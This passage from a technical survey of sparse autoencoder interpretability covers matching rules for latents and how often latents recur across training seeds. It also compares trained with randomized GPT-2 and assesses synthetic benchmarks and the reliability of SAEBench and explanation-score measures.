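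The two rules can disagree. Suppose two latents in one SAE have these cosine similarities with two latents in another:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nearest matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, so both seem to recur. One-to-one matching pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, because the total similarity of 1.15 is higher than the 1.10 from the alternative pairing. Under this rule, $a_2$ no longer counts as recurring. The rules can disagree in this way when one SAE splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent. In practice the choice matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave almost the same sets of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978.

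A pair usually counts as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The bound used earlier for soft-frozen decoders gives a probability below $10^{-77}$ that any of 16,384 uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions reaches 0.7 with a given direction. Accidental matches are more likely between real decoder directions, which favor the parts of the space where activations vary most, but the threshold is still far above chance. It is a looser test of whether two latents are the same, since at 46 degrees only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

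### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) used a strict version of the rule. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same feedforward layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

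Adding more runs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Some had excellent explanations. One that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to letters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

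Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew a more optimistic conclusion and argued that consistency across runs should be a standard requirement for SAEs. If latents change with the seed, other researchers can't replicate findings about them, and the work of interpreting them starts again with every new SAE. Their proposed measure is the average similarity of one-to-one matched decoder directions:

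$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $m$ latents. TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached 0.80.

The share of matched latents could be much lower than this average of 0.80. The average would be the same if 64% of latents had a perfect match and the other 36% had partners at 0.44. It also doesn't show which latents recur. Even two random dictionaries of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions would score around 0.15, because each direction has so many possible partners.

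Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. A dictionary meets the spark condition if no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, they must contain the same directions, up to order and scaling. For dictionaries with $m$ latents, the guarantee requires $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, which is 940,800 when $m=16$ and $k=3$. Real SAEs have thousands of latents and don't reconstruct exactly, so the theorem shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary but not that it does so in practice.

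### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov and colleagues measured recurrence for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Every SAE trained on a billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting values differed. They took one SAE as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ contained a match for each of its latents:

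$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is a direction in the anchor SAE, $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in the $k$-th other SAE, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result estimates the probability that the latent reappears in a new run, with a standard error of at most about 0.05.

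A latent counts as stable if its reappearance probability $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95, meaning it has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other SAEs, and as unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, meaning it has a match in at most four. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. In the main comparison of SAE types, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. A separate comparison of layers gave 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these shares are accurate only to within several percentage points.

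### Trained and randomly initialized GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random initial weights, using the same architecture and SAE settings. They computed the stable and unstable shares at a range of similarity thresholds, in case the result depended on the choice of 0.7. SAEs on the trained network kept a large group of stable latents over a wide range of thresholds. On the random network, the stable share was much smaller and most latents were unstable. Detection scores could still be high on the random network, so explanation scores alone would not have revealed this instability.

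Of the measures discussed so far that don't need a list of known features, this one separates trained from randomized language models most clearly. Cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that separation, because a random network's latents could also recur across runs, for example if each one stood for a single common word.

The result comes from one small model and one kind of randomization. Gerasimov and colleagues published both comparisons only as plots, so no exact figure is available for the share of stable features in the random network. The initial weights also differ in scale from the trained ones, and repeating the test with weights redrawn at the trained scale would show how much this difference affects the result.

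Poorer SAE fit is another possible explanation. If the SAEs reconstructed the random network's activations badly, their directions could be partly noise, which wouldn't recur. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report explained variance for the random network. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often reconstruct randomized Pythia models well, which makes a very poor fit less likely, though Heap and colleagues used much larger dictionaries relative to the model.

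That difference in size raises the more specific concern that the collapse may partly reflect how well the SAE's settings suit each network. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and at initialization their vectors are random and nearly perpendicular. A dictionary of 16,384 latents can't give each token its own direction, so it has to represent many tokens as combinations of latents, and many different combinations could work about equally well. TopK also keeps 64 latents active even where one or two would describe most of the activation, so the others fit whatever remains. In a trained network, related words have similar vectors, which gives the SAE common directions to find.

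One could test this by giving the random network an SAE with more latents than the vocabulary has tokens and a smaller $k$. If the stable share stayed low, the case for stability as a sign of learning would be much stronger. If single-token latents became stable, a high stable share would no longer be enough to show that a network had been trained. One should also repeat the comparison at equal explained variance, since using the same $k$ for both networks doesn't make the fits equally good.

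The frozen-dictionary control is less useful here. Suppose two soft-frozen SAEs start from different random directions, and each rotates one latent as far as the constraint allows toward the same learned direction $\mathbf{u}$. Their decoder directions are $0.8\,\mathbf{w} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$ and $0.8\,\mathbf{w}' + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$ are nearly perpendicular. Their similarity is about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the latents would not match even though both SAEs had learned the same thing. Stability would easily separate soft-frozen from fully trained dictionaries, but mainly because the constraint prevents a match.

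### What stable and unstable latents do

In the trained GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing $N$ random stable latents from the reconstruction with removing $4N$ random unstable ones. Based on the average rates, the unstable group fired about 1.6 times as often in total, so the comparison favored the unstable latents. Removing the stable latents still lowered explained variance much more, and it also worsened next-token predictions much more when the reconstructions replaced the network's activations.

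Stable latents more often had very large activations, so some of this difference may come from the size of the edits. Comparing edits of equal length would show whether the network is also more sensitive to the stable directions.

A second experiment supports the view that stable latents account for most of an SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries of 16,384 latents from the pool. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, a dictionary made from the latents most likely to reappear explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE. A dictionary made from the latents least likely to reappear did worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. The first dictionary scored slightly higher than a standard SAE on explanations (0.850 against 0.818) and slightly lower on two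 tests of targeted ablation. Some of its latents became less stable during tuning, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

The explanations of stable and unstable latents also differ. Among latents with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in the explanations of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones. The word "phrase" appears for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "wr", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 classified 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy, using only their explanations and 100 other labeled examples.

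Stable latents also had higher detection scores, with perfect scores about 4.5 times as common. Paulo and Belrose also found that latents shared by more seeds had higher average scores. So within one trained network, explanation scores give some indication of which latents will recur.

Stability does not measure abstraction, however. Both groups included latents with low and high token entropy, and the stable group included plenty of latents for single words, such as "lock" and "firm". Those could come largely from the token vectors. Filtering for stability seems to be most reliable at removing latents for word fragments and spelling patterns, where the SAE may have grouped unrelated words simply because it had to assign them to some latent.

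### When only the subspace recurs

A latent can fail to recur even though the structure it describes is real. Suppose part of the activations varies freely within a plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart can represent any point in that plane with at most two positive coefficients, and rotating them by 60 degrees gives an equally good set. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of $\cos 60° = 0.5$ with the nearest old one, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. Two SAEs could therefore recover exactly the same plane without having any matching latents in it.

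Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic version of this situation with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 independent features in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features poorly, although they covered a similar region of space across runs.

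Even in this example, a freely rotated set of directions can't fully explain the reappearance probability of 0.25. If an SAE spread 20 latents at random angles over a plane, any given direction in the plane would have a latent within 46 degrees of it 99.7% of the time, so almost every latent would seem to recur. The much lower probability suggests that most of the learned latents also pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed in other features.

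The evidence for real SAEs is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which a set of directions is spread. In sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

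The unstable latents occupy a recognizable subspace, but it is large, with 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Recurrence of the subspace is also weaker evidence of learning than recurrence of single latents, because all the SAEs are trained on the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others. The same would be true of a randomized network's activations.

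In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and measured crowding, a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Crowded latents were more stable, which fits poorly with free rotation. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a dense region seems to leave more room for rotation. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent fires. Six statistics from a single run, including crowding, together reached 0.869.

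Lim and colleagues compared when latents fire to test whether crowded latents match more easily just because they have more directions nearby. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while a latent's second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. They also rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no pair reached 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which latents had the closest partners.

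These results suggest that most stable latents are the same latent in each run rather than arbitrary members of a shared subspace. They don't show what the unstable latents are. Crowding might also help explain the collapse in a randomized network, whose random token vectors have no clusters of related words, but nobody has yet measured crowding in such a network.

### Settings that change stability

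The stable share is not a fixed property of a network. These are results from Gerasimov and colleagues for the same layer of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
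| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but reconstruct less well. For TopK, a higher $k$ improves reconstruction but lowers stability. JumpReLU reaches the same explained variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents. On the small synthetic problem that Song and colleagues used, with exactly as many latents as true features and the correct $k$, the ranking reversed, and TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU.

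Stability can break down when $k$ is too large. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3.4% at $k=256$. At $k=256$, 69% of latents never fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. The spark condition offers a partial explanation. It requires any $2k$ decoder directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible if $2k$ exceeds the dimension of the space. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so $k=256$ is exactly at that limit, where sparsity does little to single out one dictionary.

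These percentages are also not comparable with those for GPT-2. Lim and colleagues called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other two SAEs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass that test 64% of the time but would usually fall below Gerasimov and colleagues' threshold of 0.95.

The effect of dictionary size varies from network to network. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M but fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

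Very small dictionaries can be highly consistent. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, fitted SAEs with only 15 latents to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using activations averaged over whole sentences. Across five seeds, 93.3% of latents had a match above 0.7, or 14 of 15 on average. This is good evidence that their categories don't depend on the seed, but weaker evidence that the network learned them, because an SAE with so few latents has to describe the broadest patterns in the data, and a randomized network's activations also have broad patterns.

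More training data helps, but recurrence lags behind other measures. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, these are the shares of latents that matched the reference under the strict rule for encoders and decoders:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
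|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Loss recovered was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, when almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched. An SAE can therefore preserve the network's predictions well before its latents settle. The true cross-seed figures may be even lower. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same values.

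Longer training doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Recurrence also depends on details of the training recipe. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, while average explanation scores hardly changed. The success rate of steering rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But at $k=40$ the penalty left only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents alive. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE of that smaller size would do about as well, though they didn't test one.

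Using decoder directions alone, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable at $k=64$. Jedryszek and Crook found that, without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents passed a decoder-only test. Both studies used the same layer of the same model, so the difference must come from the dictionaries, the training or the details of matching. A gap in stability between a trained and a randomized network is therefore informative only if the SAE type, sparsity, width, training length and matching rule are the same for both.

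Most of these studies train every SAE on the same text in the same order. This probably makes matches more likely, since a latent might recur because each run processed the same passages at the same stage. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) instead trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents were shared across pairs of collections. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%. They also found that about 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

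Peng and colleagues studied two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and take the results as support for the idea that all representations are built from a set of basic features. According to their theory, an SAE recovers the features most common in its training text, and larger SAEs recover more of them. This would explain why SAEs differ but still overlap. It also means that features common in language are more likely to recur across texts, so recurring features still need the comparison with a randomized network.

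### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A match in decoder direction means that two latents add a similar vector to the reconstruction. They may still add it on different tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, therefore distinguish three kinds of similarity:

- *Decoder similarity* is the cosine similarity of the two directions.
- *Activation similarity* is high when the latents fire on the same tokens with proportional strength. For activations $z_j$ and $z_k$ it is $\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k] / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}$.
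- *Causal similarity* compares the changes in the network's output when each latent is ablated.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For example, a latent in one SAE might write a direction only in legal texts, while a latent in the other writes the same direction only in recipes. These two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, and each SAE uses a second latent to cover the other kind of text. Conversely, if two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, a latent for the first and a latent for the second have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

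The causal similarity of two latents depends on how similar their activations and their directions are. If the output changes linearly with the activation, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore can't have similar effects across a body of text, however close their directions are. In a real network the relation is only approximate.

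Suvorikova and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no match with a graded one. They use optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to redistribute one SAE's total activation over the latents of another. Two SAEs for a tiny language model trained on children's stories each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". A one-to-one rule would have recorded a simple match. Optimal transport sent 98.75% of the first latent's activation to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's activation, so the second latent evidently covered more.

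Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested causal equivalence directly in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent, separately ablated its one-to-one match from another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$:

$$\text{Output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

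The sums run over a set of test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half as large as the first change. Each setting had five SAEs and 2,560 pairs. A strong match is one in which both the encoder and decoder similarities exceed 0.7:

| Model and layer | Latents | All matched pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
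|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% |

Only strong matches passed, but between 11% and 41% of them failed. A short calculation shows why a threshold of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. At the layer where the ablation takes place, the same error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder similarity, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. Even with the most favorable $r$, the error can't fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$ and perfect agreement on when to fire, it is at least 0.51, twice the limit. To pass at this layer, a pair needs $c\rho$ of at least 0.87. When Li fitted a rule that predicts the outcome from the two cosines, it required a decoder similarity of 0.96.

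The error at the edited layer correctly predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one of these exceptions, the later layers enlarged the error from 0.18 at the edited layer to 0.45 at the output, and the pair failed again on new images.

Li's controls test whether the dictionary would produce matches by itself. No latent had a passing match in an SAE with fixed random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. Both results are expected because randomly chosen directions are rarely close. A more demanding control used SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. This noise keeps the directions of high variance but removes all other structure. In the two settings where Li ran this control, one pair out of 5,120 passed, so shared covariance alone rarely produces equivalent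 latents.

None of these controls randomizes the image model. If two latents add nearly the same vectors at the same positions, ablating either one will usually have nearly the same effect, whether the later layers are trained or random. The output test can therefore confirm that two runs found the same latent, but showing that the latent reflects learning still requires comparing the share of stable latents in trained and randomized networks.

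## Testing the measures on known features and repeated runs

If a measure gives similar values for a trained and a randomized network, the two may be alike in that respect, or the measure may be too noisy or insensitive to detect the difference. A gap between the values can also mislead, because it may come from chance in which examples were sampled. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't check the results directly. Instead, they have tested the measures on artificial activations made from known features and repeated the same measurements many times.

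### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 true features, each a random direction $\mathbf{f}_i$. Each activation was a weighted sum of the active features, about 20 on average. In the constant setting, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the variable setting, the probabilities ranged from about 0.000003 to 0.06, so a few features were common and most were rare. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so in principle they could have recovered every feature.

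Like Heap and colleagues in their artificial-data test, they measured recovery by each feature's cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction. The average over all $M$ features is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

It is 1 if every feature has a latent that points exactly its way. A random dictionary of this size would score about 0.35. Korznikov and colleagues summarized their results as the share of features recovered:

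| SAE type | Recovered, constant setting | Recovered, variable setting |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | almost none | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of its latents and then with larger and larger groups.

In the constant setting, the three unsuccessful types still had an explained variance of about 0.67. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. An explained variance of 0.67 sounds respectable, but random directions could do almost as well. The 20 best-aligned of 3,200 random directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28 with a given activation. By the same calculation as for the frozen decoder on Gemma, their sum explains

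$$\frac{(20 \times 0.28)^2}{(20 \times 0.28)^2 + 20 \times (1 - 0.28^2)} \approx 0.63$$

of the activation.

In the variable setting, all four types had an explained variance of 0.71, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. If they were exactly the most frequent, 8% of the features would account for about 55% of all firings, and 43% would account for about 99%. Explained variance evidently didn't reflect even this difference in the share of firings.

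Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents for every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. On Gemma, frozen TopK baselines again came close to trained ones, so they regard TopK's success as an artifact of the simple setup.

Their artificial features are independent, and they expect that correlations would only make recovery harder. But their setup is already unusually hard because its features overlap so much. They chose 32 features per dimension to match the dictionaries they fitted to Gemma, but that ratio produces far more overlap in 100 dimensions than in Gemma's 2,304. A random direction's nearest neighbor has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 among 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.09 among 73,728 directions in Gemma's space.

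### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial dataset with more realistic structure. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent are never active together. Features are also weakly correlated across the whole set, and a few are much more common than the rest.

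Their "mean max absolute cosine similarity" has almost the same name as the recovery measure above, but it compares each true feature with the nearest *other true feature*. It therefore measures how much these features overlap and doesn't evaluate an SAE. Its value is about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to the overlap of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

Their recovery score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), works like PW-MCC but matches an SAE's latents with the true features instead of with another SAE's latents. They also compute an $F_1$ score for how well each latent's firing predicts its closest true feature. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

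Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and $F_1$ but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, reconstructed well but had poor MCC and $F_1$. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, which increases their overlap, the explained variance of Matching Pursuit SAEs rose while their MCC and $F_1$ fell. These SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. A researcher who chose an SAE type by explained variance would therefore have chosen one that matched the known features poorly.

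No SAE type recovered the features perfectly. The best $F_1$ was about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. Still, later SAEs trained on the same data had an MCC between 0.56 and 0.79, against a chance level of roughly 0.15. They did much better than the three SAE types that failed almost completely in the smaller experiment, even though their data had added correlations and hierarchy.

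Real features may not resemble artificial ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not correspond to single directions, that nobody knows the right number of features or degree of correlation, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. But they argue that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. They also reproduce several patterns known from language models, including the strong probing results of Matryoshka SAEs.

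The objection is serious for any claim about how many features real SAEs recover. Good reconstruction still doesn't imply recovery, since a single counterexample refutes that inference. But these datasets test only whether an SAE finds the directions that make up its input. The directions of single tokens in a randomized network also make up its activations, so an SAE could recover them perfectly and would rightly score high on a measure of recovery.

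### An audit of standard measures

SAEBench, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced, is the most widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures. Four are sparse probing, explanation scores, RAVEL, and a variant of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The other two delete latents and observe the effect on a classifier:

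- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR).* A classifier learns to recognize a profession from examples in which, say, all the doctors are men, so it may rely on gender. The researcher deletes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced data.
- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP).* Separate classifiers recognize several professions. The researcher deletes the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier, and the score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the others.

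Chanin applied three tests. The first repeated each measurement five times on one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the difference between two single measurements has to exceed

$$t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 5% level. The factor is large because five repeats give only a rough estimate of $s$.

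To test the measures against known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and computed each measure's rank correlation with MCC. The test could not include explanation scores, which need real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

The last test followed four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B through 1.5 billion training tokens. A good measure should rise as an SAE trains, and it should separate different SAEs by more than its own fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. Separation in the table is the ratio of these two spreads:

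| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC | Separation | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.008 | – | 5.4–6.6 | rises |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 | 0.70 | 4.2 | rises |
| RAVEL score | 0.004 | – | 2.6 | rises |
| Explanation score | 0.016 | – | 1.8 | rises |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.031 | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 | falls for two of four SAEs |
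| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.086 | −0.64 | 1.5 | falls for all four |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.039 | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 | rises |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.039 | 0.60 | 1.1–1.6 | falls for all four |

SCR and TPP failed, and Chanin recommends against using either. At $N=500$, both measures would lead a researcher to prefer an SAE from early in training. Even at $N=10$, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP correlated better with MCC on features that the SAEs were too small to represent than on features they could have learned.

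The sae-probes variant performed best, probably because it averages over many datasets and chooses its regularization strength by cross-validation. Ordinary sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, but it saturated with 16 latents, where nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate on single features even though MCC varied widely. No other measure came close to explained variance's separation of 14.2. Explained variance is therefore precise, but the synthetic results show that it can still be wrong.

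Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the four designs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the RAVEL score. On sparse probing with one latent, a different design scored best with each seed.

In the frozen-dictionary results, a trained SAE beat its closest baseline by 0.029 on probing with one latent, which is below the 0.035 threshold for a single pair of measurements. Repeating the evaluation also doesn't capture the variation from retraining the SAE. Chanin's RAVEL scores had a standard deviation of 0.001 across repeated evaluations, while those of Korznikov and colleagues varied by 0.049 across trained runs. The two studies used different SAEs, but the contrast suggests that low evaluation noise can give false confidence.

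Chanin also damaged one of Google's SAEs in two ways. One version shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so that each latent fired as before but wrote the wrong direction. The other had random weights and a threshold that kept L0 the same. This comparison used fewer datasets and latents than the main tests:

| SAE | Sparse probing, five latents | Explanation score | RAVEL score | SCR, $N=10$ | TPP, $N=10$ |
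|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Probing and explanation scores hardly changed with the wrong decoder, since neither uses it. Both scores were clearly lower with random weights but stayed well above 0.5.

SCR separated the original from both damaged versions almost perfectly, but its scores fell during training for some SAEs. A measure can therefore pass a comparison with a random control and still be a poor guide to quality.

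### How far explanation scores move

Chanin's explanation scores were stable because they averaged over 1,000 latents. Scores of single latents are much less so. van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within latents}}}$$

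An ICC of 1 means that every latent keeps its score when the procedure changes. By convention, values below 0.5 count as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
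| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations. The two models are similar in size, so a larger difference in ability could matter more. The scorer was always Gemini Flash. Earlier work by Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores, so the choice of scorer is another source of variation between studies.

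For one latent, five draws of examples produced nearly identical explanations and a detection score of 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the swings to the passages used for testing. Changes in the explanation aren't the main cause of the instability. Each detection score used only about ten passages that made the latent fire and ten that didn't, so a larger test would probably make the scores more stable.

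Averaging repeated draws can also improve reliability. If one draw has reliability $r$, the average of $m$ independent draws has reliability $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$. Detection has $r = 0.18$, so it takes about 14 draws to reach 0.75. For simulation, $r$ is about zero, so averaging wouldn't produce a usable ranking of latents.

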